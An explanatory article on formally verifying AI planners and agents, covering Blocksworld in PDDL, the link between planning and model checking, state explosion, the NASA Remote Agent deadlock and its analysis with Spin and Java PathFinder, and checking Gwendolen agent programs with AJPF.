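# Verifying AI applications: checking declarative models versus generating verified programs

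## Declarative models, planners, model checkers and the programs that run

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive search to establish that a system has a stated property. Designers of digital hardware use it routinely, and since the 1990s researchers have also applied it to artificial intelligence systems that choose their own actions, such as spacecraft planning software, robot controllers and software agents. Someone must first describe what the system can do in a language with an exact meaning. For planners and agents, that language has usually been declarative, so the modeler states what holds or what is wanted, and a search or inference engine finds the solution.

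The program that eventually runs stores numbers with limited precision and drives motors that may slip, and a compiler has translated it. A proof about the description applies to the program only as far as the two agree, and the proof does not establish that they do.

### States and transitions

Nearly all verification tools work on some kind of transition system. *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* (Pecheur, c. 2000) describes such a system by the structure of a state, the set of possible initial states, and a transition relation that fixes which moves the system may make. A run is a sequence of states in which each step is an allowed move.

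In Blocksworld, the standard toy problem in planning, a robot hand stacks blocks on a table. Planning researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which began as the common input language for a 1998 planning competition, according to the tutorial *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*. The version of Blocksworld in Schwaab, Komendantskaya and colleagues' *Proof-Carrying Plans* (2019) has five predicates: `handEmpty`, `holding x`, `onTable x`, `on x y`, and `clear x`, which means that nothing is on top of x. Replacing the variables with actual blocks gives ground atoms, such as `on a b`. A state is the set of ground atoms that are true. Any atom missing from the set counts as false, a convention called the closed-world assumption, so the modeller doesn't have to write out negative facts, such as that a is not on b.

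With three blocks a, b and c lying side by side on the table, the initial state contains seven atoms: three of the form `onTable`, three of the form `clear`, and `handEmpty`. The hand can then apply an action such as `pickup_from_table`:

| Part of `pickup_from_table x` | Atoms |
|---|---|
| Preconditions (true before the action) | `handEmpty`, `onTable x`, `clear x` |
| Effects that remove atoms | `handEmpty`, `onTable x` |
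| Effects that add atoms | `holding x` |

The table has no line about the other blocks. Under the STRIPS assumption, which takes its name from a planner of the early 1970s, every atom that the effects leave out keeps its old value. Picking up b therefore produces a state in which the hand holds b, blocks a and c are still on the table, and all three blocks are still clear. (A held block counts as clear here, which is slightly odd but does no harm so long as the other actions are written with care.)

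PDDL separates the domain (the predicates and actions) from the problem (the objects, initial state and goal). Here the goal is `on a b` and `on b c`, a tower with `a` at the top. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the initial state to the goal. For this problem it can return four actions: pick up `b`, put `b` on `c`, pick up `a`, and put `a` on `b`.

### One search, two uses

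The three-block problem is small enough to search by hand. From the initial state, the hand can pick up any of three blocks, which gives three new states. Putting the held block on one of the other two gives six states with a stack of two. Picking up the third block gives six more, and putting it on the stack gives the six possible towers. Every other move leads back to a state already visited, so the search stops at 1 + 3 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 22 states. One of the six towers is the goal, and the path to it is the plan. Because the search moved outwards one action at a time, no shorter plan exists.

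A model checker can make exactly the same walk for a different purpose. It explores every reachable state of a system's description and reports any run that breaks a stated property. Its users commonly write the property in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for properties of whole runs in which G means "always" and F means "eventually". One sensible property of Blocksworld is that the hand is never empty while it holds b:

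G ¬(handEmpty ∧ holding b)

The domain file contains no such rule. Schwaab and colleagues point out that PDDL has no general method for imposing such constraints, so the rule has to follow from the actions as the author wrote them. It does, since none of the 22 states violates it.

A small mistake in the domain can lead to the other outcome, a counterexample. *Proof-Carrying Plans* (Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick, 2020), a follow-up with the same main title, uses a version of Blocksworld in which the action that puts x on y has the extra precondition that x and y are different blocks. Suppose the modeller forgets this precondition. A held block still counts as clear, so the hand can pick up b and put b on b. Given the property G ¬(on b b), a model checker would return this two-step run as a counterexample. The faulty domain has 44 reachable states instead of 22. In each of the extra states,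 at least one block rests on itself, and no action can move it again.

Negating the goal or property lets a model checker do planning and a planner do model checking. To get a plan from a model checker, one gives it the property that the goal is never reached, and the counterexample is the plan. To check a property with a planner, one makes the property's violation the goal, and the property holds if no plan exists. Computer Things' *Planning vs Model Checking* (2024), an essay in a software newsletter, says the two are mathematically the same and attributes their remaining differences to engineering. Planners look for the optimal plan and may have to run in real time for many agents. Model checkers accept a wider range of temporal properties, and their makers put more work into making traces readable because a person has to use them to fix the bug.

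Researchers began to use the connection in the 1990s. Cimatti, Giunchiglia and Traverso (1997), in *Planning via Model Checking*, built a planner from a model-checking procedure that always terminates, returning an optimal solution or, if no solution exists, failure. By 2000, Giunchiglia and Traverso had published an introduction to the approach, *Planning as model checking*. Khatib, Muscettola and Havelund (2000), in *Verification of plan models using UPPAAL*, instead took models from the planner that flew on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe and translated them into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, for the model checker UPPAAL. In their example of a rover collecting a rock, they expressed the planning goal as a property to check, and the trace UPPAAL returned was a plan. Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat (2009), in *PDVer, a Tool to Verify PDDL Planning Domains*, used the planner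 itself in place of a model checker, with a tool that turns flight rules in LTL into extra planning goals.

The equivalence holds only if the planner is complete, meaning that it finds a plan whenever one exists. Otherwise, failing to find a plan does not prove that there is none. Many planners give up completeness for speed. Raimondi and colleagues warn that such a planner may run out of time or memory or, worse, stop normally without finding a plan that does exist. If that plan breaks a safety rule, the engineers will mistake an unsafe domain for a safe one.

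Model checkers can also mislead in the opposite direction by reporting runs that no planner would choose. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, illustrate this with a microwave oven. The safety property is G ¬Error, and starting the oven with the door open leads to an error state, so a model checker reports a violation. A planner whose goal is hot food never produces that run, because it does not end in hot food, and instead closes the door first. They found the same problem in an earlier study of a spacecraft planner that had to schedule five data-producing activities with a buffer for four blocks of data. The model checker's counterexample ran both data-consuming activities while the buffer was still empty, then filled the buffer and got stuck. A sound planner would have discarded that run because it never completes five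 data-producing activities.

Their remedy is to check the property and the goal together. If p is the safety property and g the goal, the model checker receives

¬(F ¬p ∧ F g)

along with a modified model in which no move is possible once g holds. Any counterexample is then a run that breaks the rule on the way to the goal. They also require that it contain no detour, since a plan padded with useless actions could be made to break almost any rule. The price is that each check covers a single goal from a single starting state. An unconstrained check that passes covers every goal at once, and for a dangerous machine some false alarms may be worth putting up with for that.

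### Safety and security

In these terms, a system is safe if no run from an initial state leads to a bad state. Checking security requires a similar search over a larger set of moves, because an attacker may also be acting.

Suppose a visitor can move a block from a stack to the table between two of the robot's actions. The robot puts b on c, and the visitor takes b off. The robot then continues its plan by picking up a and putting it on b. Each action's precondition was true when the robot took that action, and no error occurred, but c now stands apart from the other two blocks and the tower is incomplete. To account for this, a modeller adds the visitor's moves to the transition relation and looks for a plan that works whatever the visitor does.

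In *Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking*, Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso gave a procedure for finding such plans. Their plans contain conditionals and loops, and reach the goal however the nondeterministic actions turn out. The paper is about uncertainty in general, but a guarantee over all outcomes includes the ones an enemy would pick. If the visitor can interfere only once, the robot can succeed by looking at the table before each action and redoing the lost work, but no plan guarantees the tower if the visitor can interfere without limit. More recently, in *Let's Learn Their Language?*, Hoffmann, Hermanns and colleagues argued for using the automata languages of model checkers to write planning problems directly when outside agents also act.

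Checking some security properties takes more than a search for a reachable bad state. Secrecy, for example, depends on what an observer could infer by comparing several runs.

### Why the declarative route became the usual one

Schwaab and colleagues trace the declarative tradition from Lisp and Prolog to present-day solvers, model checkers and planners. They say these languages share a syntax based on logic, a well-understood meaning, and an engine whose conclusions are sound with respect to that meaning. A program in C or Python is harder to verify because its behaviour depends on memory, libraries and the order in which threads run, and a verifier has to reconstruct from all this what the programmer intended.

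Model checkers were also attractive because they run automatically. Pecheur compares them with the theorem provers of the time, which could in principle prove properties of any design in full generality but needed an expert to guide each proof. When a check fails, a model checker returns the run that led to the failure.

Most engineers used testing instead, and Pecheur explains why it suits autonomous systems badly. A conventional spacecraft waits for commands from the ground, so testers can send it commands and compare its responses with what they expected. An autonomous spacecraft makes control decisions on board, which leaves testers fewer places to intervene. The number of situations it may have to handle grows exponentially with the system's size. Its internal processes also run concurrently, so the same inputs can produce different behaviour from one run to the next, and a test that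 passes once may later fail. A model checker controls the scheduling inside its model and tries every possible order of the concurrent steps.

The last reason is specific to AI, where many systems already held their knowledge in declarative form. In what Pecheur calls model-based autonomy, engineers describe the spacecraft in logical statements and a general-purpose reasoning engine works out the commands. Conventional code needs heavy simplification before a model checker can handle it, but a model of this kind is already abstract and often needs only translation. NASA had a translator to SMV, a model checker, for Livingstone, a system that diagnoses faults in spacecraft. Engineers at the Kennedy Space Center used the translator on a design for making rocket propellant from the atmosphere of Mars. They could write a property such as "whenever the heater is on, the temperature is high" in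 Livingstone's notation and check it without writing any SMV code. On a small planning model of a robot, SMV took 0.05 seconds, while two other model checkers, Spin and Murphi, took about 30. Pecheur attributes this partly to the declarative constraints, which SMV accepts directly as logical formulas but the other two have to simulate with a large loop.

All of this leaves the reasoning engine unchecked. Pecheur advised application developers to trust it as a C programmer trusts the compiler, and to let its designers verify it once and for all. But twenty years later, Hill and colleagues wrote that no mainstream planner had been fully verified, and that work on formalising planning algorithms had shown that even well-understood ones produced incorrect plans.

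### The price: finite models and state explosion

An exhaustive search needs a finite number of states, or at least a finite representation of them, so declarative planning languages are limited in what they can express. The fragment of PDDL that Schwaab and colleagues formalise has finitely many objects, allows negation only in front of single atoms, and excludes actions whose effect is "either this or that".

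Even so, the number of possible states grows fast. With n blocks, the five Blocksworld predicates give n² + 3n + 1 ground atoms: n² for `on`, n each for `holding`, `onTable` and `clear`, and one for `handEmpty`. Three blocks give 19 atoms, so there are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 sets of atoms. Most of these sets are physically impossible, such as those that place one block on two others at once. Only 22 are reachable, 13 with the hand empty and 9 with a block in it.

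| Blocks | Ground atoms | Sets of atoms | Reachable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 524,288 | 22 |
| 4 | 29 | 536,870,912 | 125 |
| 5 | 41 | about 2.2 × 10¹² | 866 |
| 10 | 131 | about 2.7 × 10³⁹ | 104,906,621 |

This growth is known as state explosion. Ten blocks and one hand already have over a hundred million reachable states, and a real spacecraft has more parts than that. Pecheur estimated that the tools available around the year 2000 could handle several million states. Computers have improved greatly since then, but each added block multiplies the number of states, so a faster machine can handle only a few more blocks.

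Symbolic model checking reduces the problem by using logical formulas to represent whole sets of states instead of listing states one by one. The Mars propellant model had about 10⁵⁰ states, yet SMV processed it in under a minute. Pecheur explains that the model was broad and shallow, with every state at most three transitions from the start. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. In the worst case, though, the formulas also grow exponentially.

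Models that include time are harder to check. Khatib and colleagues reported that their translation to UPPAAL worked well for models of limited size and complexity, but that complete planning models were much too complex for it. Raimondi and colleagues let a planner do the checking, partly because it can explore at least part of a state space that is too large to search exhaustively, though a partial search doesn't provide the certainty that makes exhaustive search attractive.

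### From a true statement to a correct program

When a planner or model checker succeeds, it establishes that a property A follows from a theory T that contains the description of the system. Logicians write this as T ⊢ A. Schwaab and colleagues contrast it with a stronger statement, T ⊢ p : A, which means that the program p provably behaves as A specifies. Here A is the specification, the formal statement of what the program must achieve or avoid.

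In Blocksworld, T is the domain and A could be "from the initial state, the tower is reachable". Knowing that A is true is not enough to build the tower. A plan lists the actions to take, but `pickup_from_table b` is only a name until other software turns it into signals for an arm. Schwaab and colleagues describe the usual practice as a "verification to implementation" cycle, in which a planner finds the plan by searching a declarative model, and then an interpreter or compiler turns it into executable code in an imperative language. Searching the model does not verify that second stage. They propose treating the plan itself as a program whose type is the planning problem.

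Proving a statement about a program usually requires a proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL, Agda or Lean, in which people write definitions and proofs and the machine checks every step. Proof assistants can handle induction, so a single proof can cover any number of blocks. Ordinary model checking cannot do this, so a check done for three blocks must be run again for four. Historically, the drawback of proof assistants has been the work a person had to do to find the proof.

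Every proved guarantee has a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved. For a program verified in a proof assistant, it normally includes the part of the assistant that checks proofs, the compiler, the processor and the specification. Much of the skill in verification lies in keeping this base small. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, do this for checking that a planning problem has no solution. They translate the problem into timed automata, run a fast model checker on these, and pass its output to a separate certificate checker. Isabelle/HOL proofs cover both the translation and the certificate checker. Bugs in the model checker can't make the result unsound, because the certificate checker would reject a wrong answer.

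### Where a guarantee can be lost

The model-code gap is the difference between the verified description and the program that runs, and the model-world gap is the difference between that description and the program's environment. Several things can go wrong in these gaps, and one more can go wrong before either gap exists.

Most projects start with abstraction. Engineers leave details out, often by hand, to keep the model a manageable size, as NASA researchers did when they modelled a spacecraft's control software for Spin. An omitted detail may change the result, and Pecheur gives the example of a property that holds for a system of four components but fails for five. Engineers can trace a reported error to the design or to a mistake in the model, but a clean result gives them nothing to trace. Pecheur concludes that model checking is better at proving systems wrong than at proving them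 right.

Translation can change the meaning of a description even when nobody simplifies anything. Hill and colleagues take an action that moves a vehicle from one place to another and apply it to a car that goes from the museum to the museum. The action then has two contradictory effects: the car is no longer at the museum, and the car is at the museum. They read the PDDL specification as setting no order for effects, so the result depends on the planner. In some planners the car ends up at the museum, and in others it does not. Their own first translation of PDDL into a proof assistant had a different problem. It dropped facts that an action required and left unchanged, so it rejected many good plans, which is the safer kind of mistake because people notice it.

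A less obvious problem is that models usually use exact numbers, while programs usually use floating-point approximations. Suppose a robot's empty battery gains 0.1 of its capacity ten times, and the robot may leave its dock when the charge is at least 1. In the model the robot leaves, but in standard double-precision arithmetic the sum is 0.9999999999999999, so it stays. This failure is harmless, but the same rounding in a braking-distance calculation could be dangerous.

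The surroundings may not behave as described. Grippers slip, sensors drift, and visitors move blocks. *Platform-Aware Mission Planning* (2025) includes some of this behaviour in the planning problem. The mission plan must remain safe and executable for every possible behaviour of a lower-level model of the platform and its environment. The paper presents two methods, and the one that performed better in the experiments alternates between a planner and a verification engine, refining an abstraction as it goes. This narrows the gap between model and world considerably, but the guarantee covers only behaviour included in the lower-level model.

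Finally, the specification may be wrong, and then even a correct proof and a correct compiler will produce a program that does the wrong thing. Raimondi and colleagues give the flight rule "if the rover is moving, then all instruments are stored". A model checker will report this rule as true for a rover that never moves. For each condition in a rule, they therefore look for a run in which that condition decides whether the rule holds. For the rule F(a ∨ b), "eventually a or b", the test for a is a run in which a happens at some point and b never does. If no such run exists, the engineers know that a never decides whether the rule holds, and they can reconsider what they meant by it.

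## NASA's Remote Agent: a model written by hand from the code

In May 1999 an AI system called the Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe on its way to an asteroid. Engineers on the ground gave it goals, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours, and it worked out the commands on board. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had built it from three main parts. A planner turned the goals into a plan. An executive broke the plan's tasks into commands, sent them to the spacecraft and responded when something went wrong. Livingstone, the diagnosis system whose models engineers could translate for SMV, inferred the hardware's state from sensor readings and suggested repairs.

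*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes all three parts of Remote Agent as model-based, but their reasoning engines were ordinary programs. The executive's engine was especially intricate because it ran many tasks at once in LISP. A group at Ames verified parts of the executive before and after the flight, and each time they first had to write a model of the code by hand.

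### From LISP to Promela

In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe how they checked the executive's core services in April and May 1997, while the Remote Agent was still in development. They used the model checker Spin, whose input language, Promela, describes processes that run side by side and communicate through shared variables and message channels.

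The core services kept the executive's tasks from interfering with each other. A task may need some condition to hold while it runs, such as the camera being on, and another task may need the opposite. Each task had to lock a condition in a shared table before trying to achieve it. A separate database recorded what was true on board. If a locked condition stopped holding, a background process called the daemon had to detect the mismatch between the table and the database and interrupt the tasks that depended on the condition. The daemon slept until the table or the database changed.

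The group kept the operations on the lock table and left out most other details. They also allowed only a few tasks and conditions, to keep the number of states finite and small. About 3,000 lines of LISP became 500 lines of Promela. The modelling took about 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks, and the checking took about one week more. Much of the modelling time went into translation, because LISP has many features that Promela lacks.

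They then checked two properties. The first was that a task releases all its locks before it ends, which they wrote as an assertion at the end of each task. The second was that if the database and a locked entry disagree, every task relying on that lock will end, either by itself or because the daemon aborts it. In the notation of temporal logic:

G (condition broken → F tasks informed)

The searches took very little time compared with the modelling. Versions of the model had between 3,000 and 200,000 states, and Spin searched each one in half a second to 20 seconds, using at most 7 megabytes of memory. Blocksworld with ten blocks has hundreds of times as many states as the largest version, which gives some idea of how much of the executive the group had left out of the model.

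Even so, the checks led them to five errors. One broke the first property, three broke the second, and the fifth only made some code run twice. In the lock-releasing error, a task could lose its condition just as it was about to release a lock. The daemon would then interrupt the task before the release took effect, and the task would end with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected all the other code against such an interruption, but not the releasing step. According to Havelund and colleagues, the Remote Agent's programmers thought they would probably not have found these errors otherwise, and said the study had exposed a major design flaw.

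### The lost signal

One of the three errors that broke the second property matters most for what happened later. The daemon ran in a loop, comparing the lock table with the database, repairing any mismatch, and then sleeping until the next signal. A signal wakes only a process that is already asleep, so the daemon could have missed a change that arrived while it was busy. To prevent this, the programmers gave each kind of event a counter that rose with every signal. Before going to sleep, the daemon compared the counters' total with the total it had saved, and repeated the loop if they differed.

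Suppose both totals stand at 7. Spin's counterexample then runs as follows:

| Step | What happens | Current total | Remembered total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The daemon checks the lock table and finds no mismatch | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | The daemon compares the totals, finds them equal and decides to sleep | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | A locked condition fails, which raises the counter and sends a signal | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | The daemon goes to sleep | 8 | 7 |

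The signal in step 3 has no effect because the daemon is still awake. The counter has recorded the event, but the daemon has already checked the counter, so it goes to sleep until another event occurs. If none does, the tasks carry on without the condition they depend on. The counters had reduced the time in which an event could be missed from the daemon's whole check to the gap between two neighbouring instructions, which made the error much rarer but also much harder to find by testing.

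The group proposed putting the comparison and the wait inside a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt. Step 3 can then no longer fall between steps 2 and 4. If the condition fails before the comparison, the totals differ and the daemon goes round again. If it fails afterwards, the daemon is already asleep and the signal wakes it. (The critical section has to end at the moment the daemon falls asleep, or no other task could run to send the signal.)

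A slightly different model would have missed this error. In Promela, a condition can be a statement by itself, and a process that reaches it blocks until the condition is true, according to the *Basic Spin Manual*. A modeller could have replaced the daemon's comparison and wait with the single statement "the totals differ", which is the natural way to write such a wait in Promela. The comparison and the wait would then have been one indivisible step, and the model would not have contained the error that was in the LISP code.

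Havelund and colleagues kept the two steps apart, but they had no proof that their simplifications preserved errors in general. They made most of the simplifications informally and acknowledge that they may have lost some errors. Every error they found in the model was also in the program, so they had no false alarms.

### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent's own team relied on testing. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues explain in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* why they could run so few realistic tests. The most realistic testbeds contained flight hardware, were in high demand, and could not run faster than real time. The team managed ten tests in four weeks on one of them. They ran most tests on cheaper simulators and kept the realistic testbeds for the expected course of the mission.

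Telemetry confirmed on the morning of 17 May 1999 that the Remote Agent was in control. At about seven the next morning, the ground team realised that the Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine as planned. The spacecraft was healthy, but the executive was stuck. The team used low-level commands to collect information and then stopped the experiment, with about 70% of its objectives met. By late afternoon they had found the cause in the code that executed plans.

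Two tasks in the executive were waiting for each other. The first used the same pattern as the daemon, comparing an event counter with a remembered value and going to sleep if nothing had changed. The second task sent its signal between the comparison and the sleep, so the signal was lost. The second then waited for a signal from the first, which was asleep and could be woken only by the second. Any later event would have woken the daemon in the 1997 error, but here no later event could occur, so both tasks stopped for good.

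Havelund and colleagues report that the error had not appeared in over 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed. Nayak and colleagues add that the two tasks had run the same race thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock. More hours of the same testing might not have helped much, because testers do not normally control the order in which tasks run. Some newer tools control that order. Antithesis, a company whose founder appears in a March 2026 episode of Signals and Threads, runs a program inside a simulated machine that explores its possible behaviours and can replay any failure exactly.

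The flight team wrote a correction, but the Deep Space 1 project declined to send it because it needed more testing. The project also thought the deadlock very unlikely to recur. The team instead designed a six-hour scenario overnight, and on Friday the Remote Agent ran it with the faulty code still on board. The deadlock did not recur, and the experiment met its remaining objectives.

A different problem occurred on Friday, when a message about the state of the ion engine was lost before it reached the Remote Agent, so its record of the engine's state became wrong. The error was harmless, and Bernard and colleagues never found out why the message was lost. The 1997 model covered only the lock table, so even an exhaustive search of it could not have revealed this problem.

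Ron Garret, who designed the language the team used to program the executive, explained the deadlock further in an interview, CoRecursive's *LISP in Space*. He recalls a formal proof that programs in this language could not deadlock as long as programmers used only its own constructs. One programmer could not get the behaviour he needed that way and called a lower-level LISP function. Garret blames himself for not telling the programmer about the restriction.

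The 1997 study searched a simplified model and found five errors, so "proof" is too strong a word for it. *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (Havelund, 2001) locates all five in the implementation of Garret's language. But the rest of Garret's account fits the faulty code, which reads the event counter using a double colon, the LISP notation for accessing a package's internal names. If Garret is right, even a perfect proof about the language would not have covered this program, because the proof would have relied on a rule that nobody enforced.

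### A weekend with the source code

The verification group at Ames heard about the failure and offered to help. On Friday the flight team gave the group the executive's source code and challenged it to find the error, without saying where it was. The group decided to finish before the flight team returned on Monday and had no contact with the flight team in the meantime, which it called a "clean room" experiment. The group knew only that the failure involved an exchange of signals between the planner and executive processes.

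They split into two teams. The first read the code and picked out about 700 lines that looked suspicious, though its members weren't sure that these included the error. On Saturday afternoon they handed the extract to the second team and explained its structure, but did not say what they suspected. The second team spent most of its time understanding the code. By Sunday morning it had a short model in Java, with these two lines at its centre:

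```java
if (count == event1.count)
    event1.wait_for_event();
```

Java let only one task at a time run `wait_for_event`, but the comparison was outside this protection. The group checked the model with Java PathFinder, which they had developed since the first study, and the tool reported the deadlock that had occurred in flight.

People, rather than the model checker, searched the executive by reading its code, and members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997. Once they had identified the suspect code, abstracting it took only about two hours. Java PathFinder then confirmed that the suspected sequence of events could lead to a deadlock, at least in the model.

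Engineers still use model checkers in this way after failures. *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker* (Younas, 2025) models a timing error behind an outage of Amazon's cloud services. Younas worked from Amazon's published account and some assumptions, without access to the code. Such a model can show how a failure like this might arise, but the weekend group could also compare their model with the program.

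### Automating the translation and the abstraction

Modelling had taken 12 person-weeks in 1997, so the group decided to automate as much of it as possible. The first Java PathFinder, which took eight months to develop, translated Java into Promela. It handled a large part of Java, including threads, exceptions and objects created at run time. Spin could then look for deadlocks without further instruction, and for violations of any assertions the programmer had added. In *Model Checking Java Programs Using Java PathFinder*, Havelund and Pressburger (1999) hoped that programmers would use such checks "in the loop" as they worked. The Remote Agent didn't benefit fully, because its code was in LISP and the weekend group had to rewrite the extract in Java by hand. *Model Checking Programs* introduced a later version that ran the compiled Java program itself instead of translating it into Promela.

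Besides translating the LISP program, the weekend group had to simplify it, because its event counter could rise without limit and give Spin infinitely many states to explore. They made the counter count 0, 1, 2 and then start again at 0. They had not proved this simplification safe, and in general it isn't. If three signals arrive in a row, the counter returns to its old value, so a task in the model would go to sleep where the real task would keep running. The model then includes a run that is impossible in the program and omits the run the program would actually take.

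The group later built a tool for a more reliable method called predicate abstraction, which replaces variables with true-or-false facts about them. The task's behavior depends only on whether the counter equals the value the task has stored, so the user tells the tool to remove the numbers and keep facts such as "the two counts are equal".

The tool then uses an automatic checker for logical formulas to work out how each instruction changes these facts. For example, if the counts are equal and the program adds one to the event's counter, the fact that they are equal becomes false. When the facts kept in the abstract program do not determine a new value, it can take either value, and the model checker tries both. Every run of the original program therefore has a counterpart in the abstract one, so checking the abstract program will not miss a run that breaks a safety rule. However, the abstract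 program can also have runs that the original does not, and a poor choice of facts makes it too vague to prove anything.

False alarms of this kind can take a lot of time. In *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*, Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues compared model checking with testing and other methods on a prototype executive for a Mars rover. They put real errors from the program's development history back into the code and gave teams of two people 16 hours with each of three versions. The model-checking team used the later Java PathFinder and found two of the planted deadlocks that the testing team missed.

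But the first error it reported cost the team hours. The experimenters had supplied an abstraction that let time take any value, and the team concluded that the reported run was impossible in the real program. They replaced the abstraction with a more realistic one that could miss errors. There turned out to be a real error behind the false alarm after all. With two people per method, the experiment can't settle which method is best, and Brat and colleagues say that their results do not generalise. It does suggest that abstraction remains difficult even for people who know the tool well, as these two did, and even when no one has to translate the program into a modelling language. (Someone had still translated this one from C++ to Java by hand before the experiment began.)

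### Why the first study did not prevent the failure

Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why they did not extend the 1997 study to the rest of the executive, where they might have caught the error before the flight. First, they had set out to evaluate the technology, and had neither the assignment nor the resources to check the whole executive. Second, the programmers wrote the faulty code after the study had ended.

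The second reason, which would have applied to a better-funded study too, is that a hand-written model describes the program at one point in time, so someone has to revise it whenever the program changes. Bernard and colleagues report that four engineers working half-time for six months ran the Remote Agent's formal tests, repeating many of them for six successive releases. That is about 52 person-weeks for the whole system, whereas modelling one part of the executive once had taken 12. Revising a model takes less work than writing one from scratch, but it would still have added heavily to those 52 person-weeks.

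In hindsight, Bernard and colleagues would have put more of the effort into the reasoning engines. They had chosen their tests mainly to exercise the spacecraft models, assuming this would also test the engines. That worked reasonably well for code that had been stable for years, but the deadlock was in newer code. They recommend formal methods for the engines' logic, especially for concurrent engines like the executive. The work would be expensive, but later missions could reuse the engines and share the cost.

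Havelund and colleagues concluded more broadly that engineers must verify source code as well as designs. Checking a design can catch errors early and with little effort, but code always contains more detail than the design, and any of that detail can cause a failure. The lost signal depended on the order of two adjacent operations, which a designer could easily have summarised as "wait for the next event". They believed that checking source code was already practical, since they had shown that a tool could do the translation. The remaining task was to make it work for larger programs, which would have too many states to search without a suitable abstraction.

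## Agent programs checked directly: Gwendolen and the AJPF model checker

Researchers at the University of Liverpool and their colleagues extended Java PathFinder, the tool that grew out of the Remote Agent studies, to check programs that make decisions for autonomous vehicles. They check the same program that runs, so nobody has to write and maintain a second version in Promela.

Exhaustively searching a whole vehicle's possible states is impossible because speed, position and steering angle vary continuously. The Liverpool group therefore splits the software in two. Conventional controllers keep the vehicle in its lane and at the right distance, and control engineers analyse them with their usual mathematics. A separate program, the agent, makes decisions such as when to change lane. The group verifies the agent, which uses only facts that are either true or false.

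### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The agents follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. An agent's beliefs are its information about itself and its surroundings, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. The programmer also gives it a fixed set of plans, and it chooses among them instead of constructing new ones as a planner would.

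Researchers at Liverpool and Durham designed one such language, Gwendolen, specifically for verification. Dennis, Fisher and Webster, in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, control a simulated unmanned aircraft with three Gwendolen plans:

```
+!fly [perform] : {⊤} ← +airborne;
+airborne : {⊤} ← normal, +normalFlight, +direction(straight);
+collision : {B airborne} ← evade;
```

Each plan has the form `trigger : guard ← body`. A plus sign adds something, an exclamation mark denotes a goal, and `B` denotes a belief. The trigger of the last plan is a new belief that a collision is coming. Its guard requires the agent to believe that the aircraft is in the air, and its body is the action `evade`, which other software carries out. (The ⊤ in the first two plans is a guard that is always true.)

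An interpreter runs the plans in a cycle. In each cycle, it reads the sensors and messages, turns them into beliefs, takes the next intention from a queue, finds a plan for it if the intention doesn't have one yet, and performs one step of that plan. If several plans fit, it normally uses the first one in the program.

### Running every execution

The interpreter is a Java program, so Java PathFinder can run it. In *Model checking agent programming languages* (2011), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues describe a model checker called Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) and a toolkit for writing such interpreters. In earlier work, some of them had encoded an agent language in a model checker's input language by hand. They found this tedious and error-prone, and would have had to repeat it for every new language.

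Under AJPF, the agent's program and its interpreter run inside a special Java virtual machine, together with a Java program that simulates the agent's environment. Whenever execution could continue in more than one way, for instance because a sensor might or might not report something, the virtual machine saves its state and later returns to try the other possibilities. AJPF records the resulting states and transitions and checks the property on them.

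Properties are LTL formulas with five additional operators:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B f | The agent believes f |
| G f | The agent has f as a goal |
| I f | The agent has f as a goal and has selected a plan for it |
| A f | The last action to change the environment was the agent's action f |
| P(f) | The environment makes f perceptible, whether or not the agent perceives it |

Because G stands for goals here, AJPF's formulas use □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". One property of the small aircraft program is

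B collision → ◇ A evade

which means that if the agent believes a collision is coming, it eventually takes evasive action.

To evaluate B, AJPF reads the same Java data structure that the interpreter uses for the agent's beliefs. A hand-written model would have its own variable for the belief, and someone would have to make sure that it always matched the agent's actual belief. The interpreter's designer must still choose the points in the cycle at which AJPF inspects the agent. If the agent adds a belief and drops it between two inspections, the check misses it.

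### The obstacle and the path

In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis explains the method with a robot that follows a path. Other software reduces the sensor data to two facts, whether there is an obstacle and whether there is a path. The agent has two plans: stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and follow the path if it believes there is a path. The property to check is that the agent tries to stop if it believes there is an obstacle.

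Two facts give four combinations, and AJPF tries them all. The result depends on which plan has priority:

| The agent believes there is | Stopping has priority | Following has priority |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No action | No action |
| An obstacle | Stop | Stop |
| A path | Follow | Follow |
| An obstacle and a path | Stop | Follow (error) |

A tester who tried the obstacle and the path separately would find nothing wrong with either version. Dennis says the errors her group finds are typically like this, where the programmer has not properly considered what the program should do when several events happen at once.

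### The surroundings as a Java program

Java PathFinder accepts only Java, so someone has to write a Java program to replace the sensors, the other vehicles and the road. The most cautious version supplies every combination of facts, in every order. This covers anything the real sensors could report, but the number of combinations doubles with each added fact.

Dennis gives figures for a cruise control that receives four facts: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. These facts can combine in 16 ways each time the car acts. She assumed that drivers never press both pedals at once and accelerate only when it is safe, which leaves 10. The property was roughly that, once the car has believed it is safe to accelerate, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking.

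| Environment | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 4,906 | 32 min 17 s |
| With the two assumptions | 1,677 | 8 min 22 s |

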